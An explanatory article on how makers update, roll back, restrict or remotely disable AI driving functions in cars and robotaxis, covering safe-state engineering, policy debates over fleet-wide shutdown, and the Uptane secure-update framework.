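# Rolling back and remotely disabling AI in cars and other physical products

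## What it means to update, roll back or disable an AI function in a machine

Many machines now run software that their makers can change after the sale. A carmaker can wirelessly send new driving software to a car in its owner's garage, and makers of robotaxis, robots and some medical devices can update their products the same way. Makers can also use the wireless link to restore older software, bar a function from certain roads, switch it off, or stop the machine from moving at all.

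Makers update, roll back or disable an AI function when it turns out to be dangerous. Withdrawing the function while the machine is in the middle of a task can also be dangerous, because switching off the software does not by itself make the machine safe. A laptop stops whatever it was doing when it is switched off, but a car keeps moving if its steering software is switched off on the road, and someone or something still has to steer and brake it.

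### The AI component of a car

In a car that can drive itself on some roads, cameras and other sensors produce raw measurements. Perception software, usually neural networks (programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules), uses the measurements to identify objects such as a lorry ahead, a lane marking or a cyclist. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control units convert the path into commands for the steering motor and the brakes. The maker's servers supply maps and new software. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving driverless vehicles, requires makers to document much the same components, including any "backend" outside the vehicle.

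The AI component is the learned part of this chain, together with the settings it needs to run. It includes the numbers inside the neural network and thresholds such as how certain the perception software must be of an obstacle before the car brakes, but not the brakes themselves. A maker can change how a car drives by altering these numbers or thresholds, without changing any code. UN Regulation 156, the international rule on vehicle software updates, covers both kinds of change because its text, reproduced in Glama's *UN R156*, defines software as digital data and instruction.

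*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the earlier law, also divides the driving task into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions are the small, continuous corrections of steering, braking and acceleration. Tactical functions cover perceiving the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and deciding on them. Learned software is used mostly for tactical functions, so an order that removes only those leaves a car with working brakes and steering but no means of planning its path.

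### Five remote actions

A maker can do five things to an AI function remotely. The table orders them by how much of the machine's functionality they remove.

| Action | What the maker does | What the car loses |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Installs a newer software version | Nothing, if the new version works |
| Rollback | Returns the car to an earlier version | Whatever the newer version added or repaired |
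| Restriction | Leaves a function on but bars it from some places, speeds or conditions | The function in those places or conditions, for example on motorways at night |
| Disablement | Switches off one function | That function everywhere, while the car still drives |
| Immobilisation | Prevents the whole car from moving | All use as a vehicle |

The order says little about danger. A faulty update can do far more harm than the immobilisation of a car that nobody is using.

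An over-the-air (OTA) update is sent over a wireless network, and the car checks its digital signature before installing it. The maker can order a rollback after a fault appears in use, or a rollback can happen automatically when an installation fails. The categories overlap, since a maker may use an update to restrict or disable a function.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls* that a US carmaker that fixes a safety problem by wireless update is conducting a recall, the legal process for declaring and remedying a safety defect, even if no car visits a workshop. Smith also explains that, because a maker can reach its cars wirelessly, it must decide when it finds a defect whether to disable the feature, put it into a reduced "limp-home" mode, or leave it running until a fix is ready. It must then decide how long to test the fix. The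 maker may now have to make decisions within seconds that used to take weeks.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

What a car needs after losing a function depends mainly on whether a person can take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 a human drives throughout. The feature may hold the lane and the distance to the car ahead, but the driver supervises and corrects it. At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and must be able to stop the car without human help. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to set conditions.

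Level 3 is in between. The system does all the driving, but a person in the driver's seat must stay ready to take over on request, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If the system is shut down, that person can still take over, provided the shutdown lets the system keep driving for those seconds.

SAE International calls a car's operation driverless when the car is empty or everyone in it is only a passenger, with no responsibility for taking over. In many such vehicles, nobody aboard could take over. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, similarly treats automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance as separate classes in its crash-reporting rules.

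The levels describe whichever feature is engaged, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 in a car park. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. However, SAE International notes that a driving automation system may share hardware and software with other vehicle systems. If lane keeping and emergency braking rely on the same perception software, a maker that shuts down that software to disable lane keeping could also disable emergency braking.

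UN Regulation 171, which governs driver assistance systems, leaves responsibility with the driver but warns that the better a system performs, the more the driver may trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. Drivers may therefore be least prepared to take over after a sudden disablement in the cars whose assistance had worked best, and no shutdown design can remove this weakness.

### Hazards and safe states

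A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a car drifting across a lane line or standing still in fast traffic. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition of risk from ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, and builds on it to define a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". A safe state still carries some risk, but the risk stays below a threshold. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission considers risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle doing a comparable job in comparable conditions.

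A machine can be in a safe state while it is still moving. If a car's lane-keeping camera fails and an alert driver takes over the steering, the car can be in a safe state at full speed.

When an automated vehicle cannot complete its trip, its target is a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The driving actions that get it there are called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Newer UN texts use slightly different terms. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on automated driving systems to governments on 30 July, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the draft that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped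 with the parking brake on, for example in its lane or in a parking spot.

Those two places differ considerably in risk, so Stolte and colleagues do not treat a minimal risk condition as safe by definition. It is the state that the safety mechanisms bring the vehicle to. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the surroundings, including how other road users react to the stopped car.

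Instead of stopping after a fault, a car may continue in degraded operation, with less speed, range or ability. In one of SAE International's examples, a sticking brake makes a Level 4 car pull to the left, and the system corrects the pull and continues in limp-home mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Degraded operation responds to a fault in that particular car, whereas a restriction comes from an order, often to a whole fleet, though the two may look the same to a bystander.

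A restriction shrinks the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). Leaving the domain triggers the same fallback as a serious failure, so a restriction can stop cars without switching anything off. For example, if a maker bars a stretch of road with immediate effect, every driverless car already on it is outside its domain.

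### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers can design a system to handle a fault in two basic ways. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a safe state, as when an overheating heater cuts its own power. A fail-operational system keeps its essential function going despite the fault. The second design costs more because it needs spare parts that can take over. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), it is necessary when deactivating the system cannot immediately bring about a safe state. The system must then reach safety within the fault-tolerant time interval, after which the failure becomes critical.

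Stolte and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that some authors call a system fail-operational only if it keeps its full function, while others require only that a core function last until the vehicle has stopped. Their own scheme classifies a system by its operability and performance when a combination of faults $f$ is present. The operability $o(f)$ is 1 if the system remains in a safe state while doing its job, 0 if it remains in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A value of 0 means fail-safe, and −1 means fail-unsafe. If the value is 1, the system is fail-operational when the available performance $p_a(f)$ is at least the nominal performance $p_{nom}$, and fail-degraded when it is lower.

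Their example is a car with electronic steering, in which two motors, A and B, push on the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism makes it go limp so that it exerts no force. Taken alone, motor A has failed safely, but whether the car has too depends on motor B. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If it cannot supply even that, switching off motor A has made the car unsafe, even though the mechanism worked as designed.

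The same reasoning applies to a remote shutdown order, which ends a function deliberately, whereas a fault ends it by accident. Switching off may be safe for the computer but dangerous for the car. Car designers also commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a backup built on that assumption covers the loss of the main system. A careless shutdown order could disable both the main system and the backup.

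### One "off" command, three situations

Suppose a maker finds a defect in its automated driving software and sends the command "switch the function off now".

One car receives the command while parked, when nobody is using the function it removes. The parking brake has to hold, which it does without any AI. It is easy to overlook that the next driver also needs a clear notice. Without one, they may pull out onto a motorway expecting help that no longer exists.

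Another car is travelling at 110 km/h, about 30 metres every second, with Level 2 assistance engaged and an attentive driver. If the assistance is disabled, the manual steering, brakes and accelerator must keep working, along with the power that assists them, and the warning must reach the driver at once. SAE International describes an equivalent fault in which a camera can no longer read the lane markings. The feature disengages, a message simultaneously appears on the console, and the driver must immediately resume steering. A driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road can manage that. The occupant of a Level 3 car may have been looking elsewhere, so the software has to keep driving after it asks them to intervene, which an immediate shutdown would prevent. At this speed, five seconds of continued driving covers about 150 metres.

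The last car is driverless, with two passengers, on an elevated road that has no hard shoulder. Nobody can take over. Even if the car has a driver's seat, EU law allows such a vehicle to change from automated to manual driving only at a standstill. To make a controlled stop, it needs working sensors, enough perception and planning to follow a path, steering, brakes, and electrical power for all of them. It therefore needs most of the functions the command was meant to switch off, or an independent substitute for them.

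Stolte and colleagues describe a design with such a substitute. While the normal driving software follows its route, it also computes an emergency path and a speed limit for every part of that path. A separate system named Safe Halt takes these as its inputs. Safe Halt could still stop the car after a command that ends only the normal driving software, but cutting power to the whole computer might leave only a last resort that SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy. This is a vehicle function, outside the automated driving system, that brakes the car to a controlled stop in its path.

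Even then the car is standing in a live traffic lane, so the hazard lights, the doors and the passengers' link to the operator's staff must keep working. Under the European Commission's rules, a remote operator may not drive a vehicle of this kind but may, where it is safe, ask its automated driving system to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby. The operator cannot do this if the command has switched that system off completely.

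A maker can avoid much of this by writing the command to take effect only when a car is next parked, whereas a fault can occur at any time. Waiting leaves the defective software driving the car until the trip ends, so whether to wait depends on how likely the defect is to hurt someone before then.

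## Three views on how much remote shutdown power a machine should have

A maker that waits for each car to park before switching off a faulty function accepts the risk of leaving it on to avoid the risk of disabling it while the car is moving. Engineers, regulators and operators disagree about this tradeoff. Some want the power to disable a dangerous function across a whole fleet at once. Others want the machine to keep working with reduced abilities, because suddenly removing a function also does harm. A third group sees the remote power itself as the danger and wants little of it, with control kept close to the machine. Almost no one holds only one of these views. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has made some of the best arguments for two of them.

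### Withdraw the function from the whole fleet

The case for fleet-wide withdrawal starts from the fact that robotaxis from one company run the same software. If one car makes an illegal U-turn, thousands may have the same flaw, as flyingpenguin's personal blog post *Waymo is Murder* points out. A human driver's illegal U-turn doesn't make the driver in the next car more likely to make one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled nearly its whole US fleet in June 2026 because of a single software fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 known incidents behind the recall.

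A shared fault does not average out as the fleet grows. Suppose the yearly loss from car $i$ is $C + E_i$, where $C$ comes from the shared software and $E_i$ from that car's own bad luck, such as a burst tyre. If the $E_i$ are independent of each other and of $C$, and each has variance $\sigma^2$, then the average loss per car across $n$ cars has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

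With 4,000 cars, the second term almost vanishes, while the first is as large as it was with one car. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result for coherent risk measures, a family of formulas for quantifying possible losses. Under these measures, the shared shock counts in full, however large the fleet. The paper also derives a minimum level of irreversible harm that better detection cannot lower. Remote shutdown has a similar weakness because somebody has to notice the fault first, so a shutdown ordered after an injury can prevent only further injuries from the same fault.

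Large fleets also run into rare situations more often. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman argues that each tenfold growth in a fleet turns new quirks into problems, and that a fleet of a million cars will meet even one-in-a-million situations. He therefore wants scrutiny to grow with the fleet. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and formerly advised the US road-safety regulator, wants the same. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at intersections. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that both then called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, so that its operator has to show it can handle large-scale failures.

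Cummings also wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Markey (2026), a US senator, asked NHTSA to investigate these operations after finding that companies' standards for their remote assistants vary widely. These proposals concern what a company must prove before it expands, and none would require a shutdown button. They support withdrawing a whole fleet only indirectly, as the natural response when a company cannot provide that proof.

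Koopman comes closest to the full position when he writes about school buses. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district asked the company to stop operating during the hours when the buses run, but Waymo declined. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the company should stand down near school buses until it can prove to school districts that it has solved the problem. He holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. A good average therefore does not excuse a clear-cut failure, just as an otherwise clean record does not excuse a motorist ticketed for passing a school bus. He adds that after two failed fixes, outsiders had good reason not to take the company's word for the next one.

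After the construction-zone incidents that led to the June recall, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company putting safety first would have begun a quick triage and stand-down process at the first event, eight days before Waymo's safety committee met. He also warned that piecemeal operating restrictions are "hard to pull off in practice".

Regulators have used the power to withdraw a whole fleet. After a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, they revoked the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations. China's government responded more mildly when more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis froze in traffic in Wuhan in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, which kept companies from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities. The suspension left open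 what to do about a fault in the cars already on the road.

### Keep the machine working, with less ability

The opposing argument is based on how stopping a machine affects the people around it. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) reviewed published incidents and concluded that in complex, time-critical places "stopping is not equivalent to safety". An automated car that becomes uncertain slows down or stops to lower its own risk of hitting something. This design relies on everybody else being able to adapt to a stationary car. An ambulance crew behind it on a narrow street may not be able to, and then a firefighter or police officer has to spend time moving the car. Tandon and colleagues propose a car that can recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions and accept guidance from remote staff, which requires a good deal of working software.

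Koopman also holds this view. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that immobilise themselves to avoid a crash and thereby raise the risk to others by blocking emergency vehicles. It suggests rules such as leaving the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, regardless of the collision risk the car's software estimates. A car can obey that rule only if it can still plan a path. Koopman's demand for a stand-down near school buses is consistent with this view. Waymo could continue the rest of its service, but he would have it place those situations outside its cars' operational design domain and have a car make a safe operational shutdown if it met one anyway.

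Engineers of fail-operational systems reach the same conclusion. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that after a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person outside the car must find out why it stopped and get it moving again. The paper calls this paradoxical, since engineers built the system to take human error out of driving. It proposes that privately owned cars should in the long run recover without such help. If many cars in a fleet stop together, the hard shoulder may not have room for them.

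Operators also argue that a shutdown would forfeit the benefits of their machines. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents this figure alongside the company's restrictions on motorways. If the figure is right and every cancelled robotaxi trip becomes a trip with a comparable human driver, parking the fleet would multiply injury crashes on those trips by about 5.6 (1 divided by 0.18). Parking the fleet would lower the total only if a newly discovered defect added more than 0.82 injury crashes for every one that human drivers would cause. Waymo followed this logic in its reply in Austin, where it cited 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians and kept driving.

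Both assumptions are open to challenge. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so miles driven on earlier versions may not describe the current one. Some passengers would take a bus or train if their trip were cancelled, which Koopman and Widen note is far safer than riding in a human-driven car. Cancelling the trip might reduce the risk to those passengers.

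A deeper objection is that harm should not be added up in this way at all. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it despite the lower total. They propose treating safety as a set of limits that a system must meet, with total risk as only one of them. If they are right, passing a stopped school bus breaches a limit, and no number of crashes avoided elsewhere makes up for it. Neither Waymo's statistics nor perfect crash data could settle this disagreement, because it is about whether benefits to some road users can justify avoidable danger to others.

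Cities may also come to depend on the cars. The law article *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) proposes requiring companies to maintain a fleet large enough for emergencies, and describes greater mobility for disabled people and people with low incomes as a hoped-for benefit of robotaxis. Withdrawing every car would most hurt passengers with no other way to travel. However, operators do sometimes suspend service themselves. Waymo's account of the San Francisco power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, describes updates that let its cars drive more decisively in outages, but also says that the company paused the service and had cars pull over before they returned to depots in waves.

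Public authorities mostly combine the first two views. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) called a driverless car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public" and promised continued enforcement, but it also praised the technology's potential to reduce deaths and help disabled people travel. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that take a middle course. The department, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, may limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive, and it can still suspend a permit.

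Under the same rules, local emergency officials can declare an area closed to automated vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. This remote order works only if the cars can still drive. Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" when it barred Waymo from motorways in November 2026. The cars kept serving city streets, so supporters of either view could cite the ban as support.

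### Keep the power small and close to the machine

All these arguments depend on the sender of the order having the right to send it and meaning well, but a link that can stop a whole fleet for a good reason can also be misused. Ruter, the public transport operator in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain and concluded that the Chinese maker Yutong could in theory stop its bus or make it unusable through the link it uses for updates.

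Ruter's response was to take control of the link, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025). It is developing firewalls that keep control local and introducing a delay on signals to the bus so that its staff can examine updates before they arrive. It will also set stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter believes it has to act soon because it expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure. The current Yutong bus is easy to isolate because it has only one connection to its critical functions. Ruter also expects the risk to rise as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy.

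The worry has spread beyond Norway. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treats any vehicle that exchanges signals with the outside as potentially open to remote control, and therefore as a possible national security risk. Like Ruter, it argues from what the link makes possible "in theory". Yutong disputes the facts, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they do not affect vehicle control systems (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Yutong thereby accepts much of Ruter's principle that the operator should have the final word.

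Outsiders and accidents can also disrupt a fleet, even if its maker means well. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos*, argues that robotaxis lack a cyber equivalent of the airbag, after one person got 50 of them ordered onto the same street. Tech Brew, writing about Wuhan, pointed out that robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared cloud systems, so one failure in those systems can disable many cars at once. Supporters of the fleet-wide view want a central switch because the cars share software. Critics object that the cars would share the switch too, so a fault or an intruder in it can reach the whole fleet.

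Local control creates risks. An operator that inspects every update before installing it delays urgent safety fixes, and an owner who can refuse a shutdown can go on endangering other people, who have no say. These risks are smaller for Ruter than they would be for a robotaxi company, because a bus driver can pull over and a depot manager can keep a bus off the road. In an empty robotaxi, whoever reaches the car has to be able to take control. California's rules require companies to give first responders access to a manual override.

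### What they agree on

Everyone quoted here accepts that software will change after the sale. Koopman and Widen consider continual updates necessary throughout a vehicle's life, and Ruter inspects updates instead of refusing them. No one defends cutting off a moving vehicle wherever it is. Koopman asks for a safe operational shutdown, and Waymo had its cars pull over first. The critics also want the machines to succeed. Koopman hopes robotaxis will deliver their promised benefits, and Ruter wants Oslo's passengers to have the best technology. They disagree about how much function to remove, how fast, and on whose order. Much of that disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

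1. Do remote remedies work? If an update reliably cures a defect, a withdrawal can be short and cheap. If fixes often fail, as Koopman says they did with the school buses, there is more reason to keep the function off until someone outside the company has checked the repair.

2. Is the older version safer? A rollback could satisfy both of the first two camps, since the fault goes and the machine keeps working. That holds only if the older software lacks the fault and does not bring back others, including security holes that an attacker could use.

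3. Is a stopped vehicle safe? Fleet-wide withdrawal is much easier to defend if cars can reach a harmless place before they lose the function. The stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan are the main reason to doubt that they always can.

4. Can a maker narrow a function instead of switching it off? California's motorway order assumes that Waymo's fault belongs to a kind of road and that the cars will stay off it. Koopman's warning about piecemeal restrictions is that the hazard may turn up where nobody has mapped it.

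5. Does the shutdown channel add more risk than it removes? The answer depends on how often makers need the channel to prevent harm, how often an intruder or a fault could misuse it, and how many machines one false order would reach. A channel that seldom prevents harm but could stop a whole city's buses would be hard to justify, even if nobody had yet abused it.

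## How a remote update is delivered, checked and installed

To repair, roll back, restrict or disable software in a car, the maker usually sends a package that the car downloads and installs. Switching off a dangerous function this way involves the same steps as adding a convenience feature. If a step fails, the car may keep its old defect or develop a new one.

### From the maker's server to a running car

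Engineers first build the new code and settings into a single file, called an image, and test it. They have to test updating to it from every version still running in cars on the road. In spring 2025, FCA US, the American arm of Jeep's owner Stellantis, updated the telematics box, which handles the wireless link, in Jeep Wranglers and Gladiators. FCA US's *Global Telematics Box Module (TBM) Firmware Over The Air (FOTA) Update* (2025) lists three older versions that cars would update from. A fault could affect only one of those three update paths.

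The maker then computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The car holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The car can download the image while someone is driving, because it only stores the file and does not run it yet.

Installation has stricter conditions. According to FCA US's bulletin, the car had to be in Park with the ignition off. The owner could start the update and walk away, or schedule it for later, but could not decline it indefinitely. The battery also needs enough charge to finish the installation and, under UN Regulation 156, to restore the old version if the update fails.

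Many control units have two partitions, separate areas of memory that can each hold a complete copy of the software. While the unit runs from partition A, it writes the new image to partition B, reads it back and checks its hash. It then restarts from B on trial and runs a self-test. The test may check that the sensors and neighbouring units reply, and that the neural network gives the expected output for a stored picture. If the unit passes, it commits the update by marking B as the partition to start from in future. If it fails, it goes back to A. If the power is cut while the unit is writing to B, it can still start from A, which remains complete.

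Badly broken software may be unable to trigger its own removal. The bootloader, a small separate program that runs first at every start, can trigger it instead after counting failed starts. Apertis' *System updates and rollback*, a design document for an embedded Linux system, lists a return to the last known good state among its requirements. In a test that Apertis documents, the bootloader switches to an alternative start command once the count passes three. The counter serves the same purpose whether a system keeps versioned sets of files, as Apertis does, or two partitions.

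Automatic rollback of this kind catches software that fails to start, but it will miss software that starts normally and drives badly, because a brief self-test in a parked car checks only for faults its designers thought of. Once the unit has committed to the new version, the maker has to notice the problem and order a return to the older one.

### Splitting the keys

If a single key could approve any update, whoever stole it could send any software to every car. Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle updates, divides the authority to approve updates among several keys on two servers. A working group released it as a standard in July 2019, and version 2.1.0 followed in June 2023, according to Uptane's project page. Many in the industry consider it the de facto standard, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025).

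One server, the Image repository, holds the images that the maker or its suppliers have approved, with a signed record of each image's name, size and hash. People manage it, change it perhaps every two weeks or every month, and keep its most important keys offline. The other server, the Director repository, selects the images each car should install. It has to respond to cars' requests on demand, so it runs automatically and most of its keys are online, where an intruder could reach them.

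Each repository has four signing roles:

- Root lists the public keys that cars should trust for every role, and can revoke them.
- Targets signs the names, sizes and hashes of the images.
- Snapshot signs the list of Targets records that belong to the same release, so that an attacker cannot combine records from different dates.
- Timestamp signs a short record of which Snapshot is the latest.

Uptane suggests that all records on the Director except Root's should expire after about a day. Without expiry dates, an attacker who controlled the connection could keep replaying an old but genuine response, and the car would never detect that a repair was available. Uptane calls this a freeze attack. Such an attack would also block an update sent to disable a dangerous function remotely.

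The car's main unit, which Uptane calls the Primary, performs the full check. It first gets the time from a secure source, because it needs the correct time to tell whether a record has expired. It then checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets records in that order. If they list a new image, it checks the same four records from the Image repository and compares the two descriptions of the image. The length and hashes must match, as must the hardware type and release counter if the maker uses them. The counter must not have gone down, which stops an attacker from reinstalling old software with known weaknesses. The Primary then downloads the image and checks the file against its record.

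The other control units, called Secondaries, should repeat the full check. Some have processors too slow to verify more than one signature, so Uptane lets them perform a partial check of only the time and the Director's Targets record. The damage from a stolen key depends heavily on whether a unit performs the full or the partial check.

| What the thief holds | What the thief can do | What still limits the damage |
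|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | Order genuine images in combinations that do not work together | Units with the full check reject images that the Image repository has not signed. Units with the partial check can accept malicious software if the thief can also reach the car's internal network |
| One supplier's key | Sign malicious software for that supplier's units | The thief still has to publish it on the Image repository and get the Director to order it |
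| One Root key | Nothing with that key alone | Uptane suggests that five of eight administrators should have to sign |
| The time server's key | Make valid records look expired, or expired ones look current | Units reject any time earlier than their last update, so the thief cannot force a return to older software |

At minimum, Uptane suggests giving a supplier two keys and requiring a signature from either one, so that the supplier can still sign if it loses a key. But an attacker then needs to steal only one key, so Uptane recommends requiring more signatures from suppliers whose keys cover more units.

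Recovery from a break-in at the Director can be slow. The maker can use Root to revoke the stolen keys, but Uptane's deployment guidance advises the maker to consider bringing every car to a dealer, both to inspect the cars and because units with only the partial check have no secure way to change keys wirelessly. A company that relies on wireless remedies could then face a physical recall of its whole fleet. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* describes how earlier researchers used mathematical verification to find several flaws in Uptane's design, which they disclosed to the Uptane Alliance.

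Uptane uses signatures to check who approved a software image, but it does not check the quality of the software. An image passes every check even if an attacker slipped malware into it before the maker signed it, or if it contains an ordinary bug.

### When several control units must change together

Suppose a new version of the perception software sends the distance to an obstacle in a new format, which only the new version of the braking software can read. If only one of the two units updates, automatic braking may fail even though both are running genuine, undamaged software. With 10 units that can each be on the old or the new version, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the maker will have tested only a few.

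If each of the 10 units installs its update correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.999^{10}$, or about 99%. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, about 1,000 would end up with a mixture of old and new software. An attacker can cause the same result by blocking part of an update.

Under Uptane, every unit signs a report of the image it is running, and the Primary collects these reports into a manifest for the whole car. The Director compares the manifest with its inventory and picks a set of images that should work together. Uptane requires the Director to account for dependencies and conflicts, but lets the maker choose the method. Checking the reports also burdens the server. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calculates that a car with 100 control units requires 100 signature checks every time it connects, and proposes combining them into a single proof.

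The Director receives no report of a partial failure until the car next connects, which may take days if the car is in an underground garage. The car therefore needs its own rule for handling one. For example, every unit can write the new image to its spare partition and wait until all of them have confirmed a good copy. They then restart together, and if any unit fails its self-test, they all return to the previous image.

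That works only if every unit has a spare partition. A unit with little memory has to overwrite its only copy of the software, so Uptane recommends first storing a backup elsewhere, such as on the Primary. If the backup fails too, the car may have to leave the automated function off. A person can still drive it if the manual steering and brakes do not depend on the mismatched units. Otherwise, the failed repair immobilises the car.

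Alternatively, engineers can write each new version so that it also works with the old versions on neighbouring units. Units can then update one at a time, in any order, but the engineers have many more combinations to test.

### Releasing to a few cars first

A maker can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small part of the fleet and widening the release only if no fault appears. How much reassurance this gives depends on how far those cars drive. If a fault occurs at a rate of $p$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is about $e^{-pm}$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

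$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A first stage of 500 cars, each driven 40 miles a day, covers 20,000 miles a day. At that rate, the cars need 15 days to drive the 300,000 miles required to catch a fault that occurs once per 100,000 miles, and about 41 years to drive the 300 million miles required for a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles. Fatal crashes on US roads are about that rare, so a small first stage cannot show whether an update has made them more frequent.

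| Cars in the release | Fault once per 100,000 miles | Fault once per 1 million miles | Fault once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 days | 150 days | 15,000 days |
| 10,000 | 18 hours | 7.5 days | 750 days |
| 1 million | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours | 7.5 days |

The bottom row shows how quickly a large fleet runs into faults that were very unlikely to appear in the first stage. After 15 days without an event, the maker can be 95% confident that the fault occurs less than once per 100,000 miles. At just under that rate, a million cars would still have nearly 400 events a day.

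These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the first cars drive in the same conditions as the rest and somebody recognises the event when it happens. For example, 500 cars in Arizona in June will not reveal a fault that occurs only in snow. If the old software sometimes failed in the same way, a single event proves little, and the maker needs many more miles to detect an increase.

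When an update repairs a dangerous defect, cars that are waiting for it may crash in the meantime. Suppose 100,000 cars have a defect that causes one crash per 10 million miles. If they wait 15 days for the first stage to finish and each drives 40 miles a day, they cover 60 million miles and have about six crashes because of the defect. A maker may reasonably rush such a repair, although a rushed repair is also more likely to contain a fault. The stages can be shorter if the update only switches a function off, because the maker then has less new behaviour to test.

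### Simulation and shadow running

Engineers can use both simulation and shadow running to look for rare faults before the new software controls a real car. In simulation, the software drives a virtual car. Engineers can repeat a rare scene, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, thousands of times with small changes instead of waiting for the fleet to encounter it. The results depend on how accurately the sensors and road users are simulated, and a hazard that nobody has modelled will not appear. Simulated miles also cannot simply replace real ones in the $3/p$ formula unless the simulator reproduces how often each hazard occurs on the road.

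In shadow running, the car feeds real sensor data to the new software, which computes what it would do while the old software or a human driver controls the car. The maker studies the moments when the new software would have acted differently, for example by braking for a plastic bag. Because the new software cannot steer or brake, the whole fleet can run it at little risk. A million cars would cover 300 million miles in 7.5 days.

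Shadow running doesn't test the effects of the new software's decisions, because the old software still controls the car. If the new software would have braked two seconds earlier, the car doesn't brake at that point, and the driver behind never has to react. A difference between the two versions may not be a fault, so engineers have to judge which was right. Shadow running also needs spare computing power, which some cars lack. A staged release is still necessary to find faults that appear only when the new software controls a car in real traffic.

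### The Jeep Wrangler 4xe update

In October 2025, an update cut the drive power of some Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Automated-driving software reaches cars through similar steps, though this update did not involve it.

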